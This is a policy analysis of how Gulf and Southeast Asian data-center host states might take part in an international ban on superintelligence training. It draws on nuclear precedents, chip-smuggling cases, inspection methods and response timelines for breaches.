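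Guaranteed access to permitted AI would probably interest the widest range of hosts, and it would cost little to provide because the models already exist. Hosts have reason to want the guarantee in writing, since American restrictions can leave a country with data centers but without the best software to run in them. The National (2026) reported on such restrictions affecting some of Anthropic's models. The company said the Commerce Department had spoken of a risk that someone could compromise the models and that they could fall into the wrong hands.

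Nuclear diplomacy offers a model for such a guarantee. The IAEA keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose suppliers cut them off for political reasons, and the UAE gave $10 million toward it. An AI reserve could hold computing capacity and approved models at several declared sites and release them under rules that neither founding power could change alone. The reserve would do more to reassure an importer such as Thailand than Abu Dhabi, which wants to sell AI services as well as use them.

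### How the UAE gave up uranium enrichment

The UAE has already given up a sensitive technology in return for foreign supplies. About 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and weapons need around 90%. Centrifuges enrich uranium, which means they raise this proportion, and the same machines can make fuel or bomb material. A country can also get bomb material by reprocessing used fuel to extract plutonium.

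In a 2008 policy paper, the UAE said that it needed nuclear power to meet its growing demand for electricity, and that it would not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. It then negotiated a 123 agreement, which American law requires before American companies can sell a country reactors or their main parts. The Bush administration signed one version in January 2009. The Obama administration signed a stricter one that May, which turned the UAE's policy into a binding promise. If the UAE enriched or reprocessed, the United States could end its cooperation and demand its equipment and material back. Before American exports could begin, the UAE also had to accept the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA powers to look for undeclared nuclear activity.

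The agreement took effect on December 17, 2009. Ten days later the UAE ordered four reactors from a South Korean group for about $20 billion. No American company won the main contract, but the Korean design used American technology, so the sale depended on the agreement. The first reactor at Barakah, in the west of Abu Dhabi, joined the grid in 2020 and the fourth entered commercial service in 2024. Together the four reactors supply about a quarter of the country's electricity.

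American officials began to call these terms the "gold standard" and wanted other countries to accept them. In an agreed minute attached to the text, the United States had promised the UAE terms no less favorable than it gave any other state in the Middle East without nuclear weapons. If a neighbor got a better agreement, the UAE had the right to negotiate changes to its own, but no guarantee that Washington would agree to them.

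### How Saudi Arabia held out for more

Saudi Arabia refused to make the same promise. Its crown prince said in 2018 that if Iran built a nuclear bomb, the kingdom would follow as soon as possible. Talks on a 123 agreement ran through Trump's first term and Joe Biden's presidency, according to *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia* (de Guzman, 2026). The United States and Saudi Arabia announced a deal on July 22, 2026, and Trump sent the text to Congress on August 24.

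| Term | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | The UAE renounces it | Possible after a two-year joint study, up to 20% |
| Additional Protocol | Required before American exports | Not required |
| Inspections beyond the IAEA's basic ones | Covers undeclared activity anywhere in the country | A bilateral arrangement, apparently only for sites that involve American cooperation |
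| Right to match a neighbor's terms | Talks on request | None reported |
| Status | In force since December 2009 | Expected to enter into force in December 2026 |

The 20% ceiling is less reassuring than it sounds, because uranium enriched to 20% has already had about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90%. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) concludes that the deal will increase the risk of a Saudi nuclear weapon and set a dangerous precedent. Two side letters on how to carry out the deal remain classified. Richard Nephew, a former State Department official, took a more favorable view once the text was public, in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (2026).

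Trump has also insisted that cooperation will proceed only if Saudi Arabia joins the Abraham Accords, under which the UAE and other Arab states recognized Israel. ABC News' *Trump administration sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress* (2026) reported that the administration repeated this condition when it submitted the deal. The deal's text does not include the condition. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, still expected the agreement to take effect later in December. It warned that the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers, could make the deal difficult to implement.

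The Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat reported on July 26 that the UAE had invoked its clause and demanded the same terms as Saudi Arabia. Even if the report is wrong, the Saudi text gives the UAE good grounds to ask for them.

### What carries over to AI chips

The UAE's nuclear agreement is encouraging for an AI ban, because a rich Gulf state accepted intrusive inspection and a permanent limit on its use of a technology in return for reliable supply. It has kept the bargain for 17 years. But the UAE had no enrichment plant to give up and hardly needed one, since buying fuel for its four reactors is much cheaper. A host that joined an AI ban would have to give up one of the most valuable uses of equipment it already owned.

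Inspectors would also have a harder job. Enrichment takes place in a separate plant full of centrifuges, which the UAE doesn't have, but a data center can use the same chips to serve customers and to train models. A host could come closest to the Emirati promise by accepting chips that are poor at large training runs. Under Article VII of the draft, the technical body could limit the speed of the connections between chips. Large models need very fast links within a rack to run well, but many racks can serve customers separately, so slow links between racks would hurt training much more than inference.

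Suppliers can keep enforcing a nuclear bargain after construction because reactors need fresh fuel about every 18 months. Installed chips need nothing comparable, although operating permissions that expire would give suppliers similar leverage. The coalition would have a stronger bargaining position than Washington had in the Saudi nuclear talks. Riyadh could have bought reactors from Russia or China, and the American deal was partly meant to counter both countries' influence, according to The Week's *A new arms race?* (2026). Riyadh has no second supplier for the best AI chips, and under a ban China would also refuse to sell it chips.

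The Saudi deal rewarded Saudi Arabia for waiting. If late joiners to a ban could expect better terms, every host would have a reason to delay, and some would keep adding chips while they waited. A clause like the UAE's could reduce that problem by making it safe to join early. If all eight host states had one, the coalition would have to extend any concession for the last holdout to the other seven, and it could cite that obligation when refusing.

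Equal treatment becomes dangerous if the coalition still grants one host a concession, because the others could then claim it too. The coalition could afford to repeat a modest payment eight times, but relaxing inspections in eight countries might end the ban. It could therefore promise equal treatment on money and market access while excluding inspections and training limits from negotiation. Washington has not achieved equal treatment on chips so far. The UAE's exemptions of July 2026 gave it better terms than Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and without an agreed rule on equal treatment, each neighbor has a reason to bargain for its own exception.

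### What host states have signed so far

Host governments have made several diplomatic commitments on AI, but none of them bans ASI. The most developed are with the United States. Pax Silica, a US-led group launched in December 2025, aims to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to finished chips. Qatar and the UAE were its eighth and ninth signatories, according to the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that by June 2026 the group included 24 countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan. Bean also notes criticism that the group is non-binding and centered on the United States.

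| Initiative | Main content | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Declaration (November 2026) | Protecting sensitive technology and AI supply chains | United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, UAE, Britain |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, but neither the United States nor China |
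| UN framework (November 2026) | A global system for managing AI risks, with independent oversight | None yet, because it is only a call for one |
| Manchester Compact (November 2026) | Human control of AI, with independent checks | None yet, because Britain has only proposed it |

The San Francisco list in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) does not include Saudi Arabia or Malaysia. The declaration proposes five working groups, including ones on supply chains and AI adoption, according to Al-Monitor. Its members want to build more AI. The Times of Oman headline described the aim as securing "super intelligence supply chains", and the founding Pax Silica text, in the Lithuanian government's published copy, offers trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads the group,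 told a Pax Silica event in June that it saw danger "through the prism of threats to our critical infrastructure and cyber security", The National reported.

Singapore's experience may make other hosts cautious about promises of access to chips. It signed the San Francisco Declaration on November 15, and four days later the Commerce Department put it on the new list of countries that need licenses for advanced chips. A host considering a ban would probably want a treaty that guarantees its right to buy chips and also binds the Commerce Department.

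Beijing treats the American group as hostile. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily called the declaration an "exclusive small circle" that politicizes the AI supply chain. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang made China's own proposal, a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Li presented it as a way to share AI more widely and coordinate national rules, with no limit on how large a model anyone may train. A ban led by the United States and China could hardly use either forum, because each exists partly to compete with the other.

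The remaining initiatives come closer to a ban's purpose but require little so far. The Next Web reported that the Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked governments on November 23 to develop a global framework within a year, according to Al Jazeera. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office says Britain will pursue it as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Saudi Arabia, Indonesia and Brazil belong to the G20, as do the United States and China, so the compact may be the first of these texts that three host states negotiate with both founders of a future ban. The UAE, Qatar, Malaysia and Singapore are not members and would need invitations to take part.

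### Whether middle powers could start a ban themselves

Some proposals would begin without the United States and China. In eva b's plan on LessWrong, middle powers would agree among themselves not to develop ASI, then pressure countries outside the agreement by ending AI hardware exports to them and restricting imports of their AI services. Members would impose penalties jointly and increase them as an outsider's AI research became more dangerous. As the coalition grew, staying out would become increasingly expensive for the United States and China.

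Such a plan needs members that control something the superpowers cannot replace. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan qualify because they supply chipmaking machines and memory chips. Together they could slow American and Chinese AI development considerably, but their exporters would lose a lot of revenue, and their defense might suffer because all three rely on American protection.

The host states have no comparable product. They could refuse to let anyone train large models in their territory, but Nusajaya, the largest known foreign site, has less than 3% of the world's AI computing capacity, and American developers could move most of the work home. The hosts could also restrict American AI services, though their own ministries and companies increasingly rely on them. If they sold their shares in American developers, other investors could buy them.

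Washington could retaliate quickly by ending G42's exemption from chip licensing and refusing licenses to Humain, Qai and buyers in Southeast Asia. The American tenants at Stargate UAE and the planned xAI site in Saudi Arabia would object to a local ban on the work they came to do. A host that acted first would therefore risk its whole AI industry to prevent a small share of the world's training.

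The history of nuclear weapons provides some evidence of which hosts might join a ban that the great powers opposed. In 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It entered into force in 2021, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia have ratified it, and Brazil has signed. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE voted for the text but never signed it, while Singapore abstained. The countries that ratified had no nuclear weapons to give up, so the treaty required much less of them than a training ban would. Still, the hosts that stayed out were those most dependent on American military protection or closest to Washington.

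A conditional promise would suit such states better. A host could pass a law that forbids training runs above the draft agreement's limit but takes effect only when the United States and China adopt the same limit. Until then, the host would lose no chips or tenants, and Washington would have little to punish. But every government might wait for another to act first, as has happened with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It opened for signature in 1996 but cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and the United States and China are among those that have not.

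## Detecting a banned training run and responding to it

Other governments would have to find a host state's data centers and learn what the chips inside were computing, whatever terms the host had accepted. Satellites, electricity use and sales records can reveal a large site from outside the country. They reveal far less about what the chips are computing, because a busy chip can draw about as much power when it trains a banned model as when it answers questions with a legal one.

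### Finding the data centers

Scher and colleagues judge how easily governments could find clusters of different sizes, and how soon after the draft agreement takes effect they should have each size registered. The power figures below assume that 35,000 GB300 chips need 100 megawatts.

| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Chance of finding it | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 114 MW | Hard to hide | Day 1 |
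| 10,000 | 11 MW | Intelligence services can probably find it | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 MW | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Below this size, it may be quite difficult | Day 100 |
| 16 | 18 kW | Likely to be challenging | Year 2 |

Article V gives Parties only 120 days to declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, so Parties will probably declare the smallest ones late, according to the draft's appendix.

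The smallest clusters are the hardest to find, but they are also the least dangerous. A thousand H100s use only about as much power as a large hotel, but they are too few to train a strong model quickly. A hidden cluster of 10,000 would need about ten months for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which would give intelligence services time to look for it. With more efficient chips, the same run would need a smaller building and less power, which is one reason the draft restricts research into better chips.

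The largest Gulf projects are easy to find because their owners announced them, but it is harder to learn whether they are operating. Just Security reported in July 2026 that satellite images suggested Stargate UAE was moving forward despite the war, but images of a construction site cannot show how many chips are running. Electricity records would help, but in the UAE they belong to state utilities, so outsiders would need the cooperation of the government they were checking.

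A host could use the region's heavy industry to hide a site. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting aluminum smelters and desalination plants, because both need power lines like those of a large data center. The Al Taweelah smelter in Abu Dhabi has a gas-fired power plant of roughly 3 gigawatts beside it, and a 100-megawatt data center would use only about 3% of that. Inspectors could visit all of the Gulf's half dozen or so smelters within weeks, but the region has hundreds of desalination plants.

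Inspectors can use sales records to look for a hidden cluster without first finding the building that houses it. If suppliers had shipped 35,000 GB300s to a country and inspectors counted only 33,000, the missing 2,000 could form a cluster of up to 5,000 H100-equivalents. This works only if investigators compare the records with the chips before anyone moves the chips.

### How long chip diversion has gone on

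The clearest recent case is Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers, including to Chinese companies. American officials suspect it of diverting chips to China, and it has denied wrongdoing. The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) says Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected the company with Singaporean police.

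Commerce took another 17 months to blacklist Megaspeed. On November 23, 2026, it added the company to the Entity List, which bars it from buying American chips without a license (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). In the same filing, Commerce named six other businesses in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia and cited a "significant risk" of diversion (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned eleven days earlier after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, so publicity may have prompted the listing as much as evidence did.

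Indonesian police searched the premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary in early 2026 at the FBI's request. According to an unnamed official cited in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026), they found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, but no chips. The official said investigators believed that much of the hardware had gone to China. The search took a few hours and established whether the chips were on site, which could not be done from sales records, but it took place more than a year after the investigation began.

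Other cases suggest that Megaspeed is not unusual:

- American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six separate smuggling investigations, according to the Department of Justice.
- Malaysian customs seized AI servers worth about $12.1 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport and linked them to a smuggling syndicate, according to Evertiq's *Malaysia seizes AI servers in suspected chip smuggling network* (2026).
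- A Chinese national faces charges over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each held eight chips, a common number, that would be more than 7,000 chips.

Seventeen months would be enough for four projects of the kind described earlier, each with a 10^26 FLOP training run and its experiments. This comparison is rough and may overstate the delay, because investigators may hold back a listing to protect a criminal case and would presumably act faster on superintelligence than on smuggling. But the known cases exclude undiscovered diversions, so the typical delay could also be longer.

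### What inspectors can learn inside

Without the continuous access that the draft gives them, inspectors would have to trust meters, cables and computer logs that the owner controls. They have to confirm that the chips match the register and that no extra cable bypasses the monitoring equipment.

Inspectors could then check power use and network traffic for signs of a large training run. In such a run, thousands of chips exchange partial results in step, so their power use rises and falls together and heavy traffic flows between racks. Chips that serve customers work more independently, and their load follows the customers' day. A skilled operator could disguise some of these signs, so the draft also lets inspectors rerun declared work. The operator records which program each chip ran, and inspectors repeat a random sample to see whether the results match.

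Inspectors can check a small sample of the recorded work. Suppose an operator secretly uses 5% of its chip-hours for training and gives false records for them. If inspectors rerun 60 randomly chosen pieces of work, they have a 1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95% chance of picking at least one false record. They would have to do this every few days, because 5% of 35,000 GB300s could reach the draft agreement's limit in under a week.

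Some banned work would be hard to recognize even from inside. Training a model to reason, for example, looks like ordinary inference while the model is writing out its attempts. Scher and colleagues also say it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous research.

Article VII allows lighter physical inspection at sites that matter to national security, with more automated monitoring instead. Military data centers are the obvious candidates. In the UAE, the armed forces can already import chips without a license, so the sites with the lightest physical inspection could belong to the buyer with the fewest import restrictions.

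People who work at a site may notice what instruments miss. Article X protects whistleblowers, cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them, and requires Parties to offer them asylum. Foreign engineers in the Gulf can return to their home countries, which makes reporting easier, but it is not safe while they and their families are still in the Gulf.

### How fast a breach could unfold

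Suppose a host openly breaks the ban with 35,000 GB300s, either with inspectors still on site or after expelling them. The table assumes that inspectors on site notice the run within a day and that a cluster seized from an American operator takes 30 days to restart. It also assumes that the Executive Council agrees on a response two weeks after the host's explanation is due, though the draft sets no deadline for that decision.

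| Event | Inspectors stay | Inspectors expelled from a national champion's cluster | Inspectors expelled from a seized cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other governments notice | Day 1 | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Host's explanation is due | Day 6 | Day 5 | Day 5 |
| Council agrees on a response | Day 20 | Day 19 | Day 19 |
| Host completes 10^26 FLOP | Day 33 | Day 33 | Day 63 |
| Host completes it after new experiments | Day 132 | Day 132 | Day 162 |

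Under Article XI, a government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the host had already done its experiments and its cluster was working, the coalition would have about two weeks to stop a run once it had made its decision. A host could do some of those experiments legally, since training runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval.

The schedule is too slow for larger clusters. If Epoch AI's October estimate for Nusajaya is right and all its chips could work together, the site could perform 10^26 operations in five days, before Malaysia was required to give any explanation. Stargate UAE would finish even sooner at its full planned capacity of one gigawatt.

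Expelling the inspectors would alert other governments immediately, but it would also remove their best evidence. They could see that the site was still drawing power but would have to guess why. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors in December 2002, and the UN Security Council did not impose sanctions over the country's nuclear program until October 2006, after its first bomb test.

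Cutting off new chips would hardly affect any of these runs. At the failure rate estimated earlier, the host would lose about 3% of its chips in 132 days. A cut-off works much better against a host that is still waiting for deliveries. A host with only 3,500 GB300s would need 11 months for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and refusing to deliver more chips on day 20 would leave it with no faster option.

### What governments would have to agree beforehand

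Two articles of the draft prevent disputes that could waste time. Under Article VII, chips must be switched off if the technical body cannot verify their use, so a host that expelled inspectors and kept its chips running would be in breach regardless of what they were computing. Under Article II, unauthorized AI development above the limits counts as an attempt to build ASI, so a host could not defend itself by claiming a harmless purpose.

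It does not make any penalty automatic. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did, through a procedure called snapback. Once a participant complained, UN sanctions returned after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no ally could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. A ban would need a similar but much faster procedure, because 30 days is nearly the length of the training run in the table.

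For example, governments could agree that if a site kept running for more than 24 hours after losing its monitoring, suppliers would stop shipments, foreign operators would lock their systems and banks would freeze listed assets. These companies would need legal orders in advance. False alarms would be a danger in the Gulf, where a missile could knock out the cameras, so the host would need a quick way to let inspectors back in and get the penalties cancelled.

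Governments could also limit the size of linked clusters so that a banned run would always take longer than the response. For a 10^26 FLOP run to take at least 60 days, a cluster could contain at most about 19,000 GB300s. Nusajaya would have to split its chips into about a dozen groups with only slow connections between them. Legal inference could continue, but a team with good methods for training across slow links could recover some of the lost speed.

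### The responses and what they would cost in the Gulf

| Response | Time to take effect | Effect on a run already under way |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Days | Stops it if the host government agrees |
| Chip cut-off | Days to stop shipments, months or years to weaken a cluster | Almost none |
| Financial sanctions | Days to freeze money, months to cause hardship | None directly |
| Withdrawal of operators | Hours to days | Stops it at an American-run site, at least for weeks |
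| Disabling the site | Hours to days once ordered | Stops it there |

**Diplomacy** would require little except time, and it would probably be enough when a tenant had deceived the host. Article IV requires a government that discovers a banned run to halt and report it. But a ruler who had ordered the run could use the talks to delay a tougher response.

A chip cut-off would cost suppliers their sales, though a ban would already have reduced demand. A host's existing chips would decay slowly, but a cut-off would hurt it sooner because lenders react to the threat. In November 2026, before Washington had published its new rule, bankers said they had halted about half the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

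Financial sanctions could badly hurt Gulf governments, because their banks need dollars and most of their currencies are pegged to the dollar. They would also hurt the countries imposing them. Gulf funds have invested in American AI companies and promised much more, and freezing their assets would lead other rich states to move money out of Western markets. China is the largest buyer of Gulf oil, so it would resist sanctions on energy. The coalition would probably exempt oil and gas, which would leave the host with its main source of income.

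**Withdrawing operators** would work fastest at a site like Stargate UAE, where OpenAI and Oracle could lock the machines before their staff left. Both companies would lose computing capacity, and the host would still have the chips. Withdrawal would have little effect on a national champion's own cluster, which would lose only the foreign engineers who chose to leave. Because withdrawal is quick, it makes sense to do it on the first day, before sanctions, even though it seems more drastic.

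**Disabling the site** could mean cutting its power, sabotaging it with a cyberattack or bombing it. Article XII calls these "Protective Actions" and reserves them as a last resort, after measures such as sanctions and visa bans. But in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations" it doesn't require those measures to come first, and nearly every breach in the timeline would qualify.

The United States would be attacking a country that hosts American forces. It has major air bases in Qatar, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and its Fifth Fleet is based in Bahrain. The host country could respond by closing a base or threatening to. In 2005 Uzbekistan evicted American forces after a much smaller provocation, when the United States criticized it for killing protesters. An attack on Stargate UAE would also destroy equipment that American companies depend on.

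An attack partway through a training run may not end it, because developers regularly save copies of the half-trained model. A host whose cluster was bombed on day 20 could move the latest copy to another site and continue. Scher and colleagues want chips in fewer places partly because fewer sites are easier to disable, and they expect the threat of being disabled to deter cheating. The UAE's plan to spread out its campus would weaken that threat.

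Article XII also allows any Party with credible evidence to act without the Council's prior approval. The acting state must publish its reasons, limit the damage and stop when the threat ends, and the Council reviews the action afterward. If Iran joined the agreement, it could cite this article to justify striking a campus it has already threatened to destroy. Gulf governments would have good reason to insist, before signing, that the Council approve any action in advance, even though this would slow the response to a real breach.

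### When an ally breaks the ban

Any Party may request a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But the Council decides by consensus, so either founder could block an inspection of a friendly host. The United States, for example, could protect the UAE by withholding its consent.

American policy toward Pakistan's nuclear program is a close precedent. From 1985, American law barred most aid to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that the country had no nuclear weapon. Presidents certified this until 1989, while Washington needed Pakistan for the war against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. They stopped in 1990, after the Soviet army had left. The UAE's help against Iran could put an American president in a similar position.

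The Megaspeed case suggests that relations with a rival can cause the same delay. Donald Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to restrict the company to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026). Trump was speculating about Lutnick's motives, but he said he understood both sides of the argument.

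### When governments dispute the evidence

Officials may also disagree in good faith about what happened. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed. Washington and Beijing could easily disagree about a building neither has entered if two departments of one government can disagree about a company they have investigated for two years.

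Much of the evidence would come from spies and satellites, and the government that collected it might refuse to reveal how. Other states might doubt that evidence because they remember that the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist. Inspections would help, but the draft lets the suspected country reject individual inspectors and limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. Agreeing on a list of inspectors in advance would prevent a host from spending the first week arguing over names.

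### When a founder uses the host as a proxy

The most dangerous breach would be one arranged by a founder of the ban. An American company could train a banned model in Abu Dhabi under an Emirati company's name, with Washington's quiet approval, and China could do the same through a partner in Southeast Asia. The founder would get the model while appearing to obey the ban at home, and in return the host would get protection that its rental income could not buy.

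The draft makes such a scheme hard to conceal from the other founder. Article X requires the technical body to give both powers all its information unfiltered, and each also gathers its own intelligence. But if Beijing suspected an American proxy in Abu Dhabi, Washington could block the inspection and any penalty that needed the Council's consent. China could impose its own sanctions or try to disable the site. An attack near American troops could start a war between the two powers, so Beijing might decide to restart its own training instead.

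Permanent joint teams of American and Chinese inspectors would make a proxy run much harder to start. The United States would have to accept Chinese inspectors inside OpenAI's data center, close to an American air base, and China would have to accept Americans inspecting its companies' servers in Johor. Governments could also bar a founding country from voting on inspections of sites that its own companies operate or rent, but the United States and China would have to give up that veto before either had a proxy to protect.
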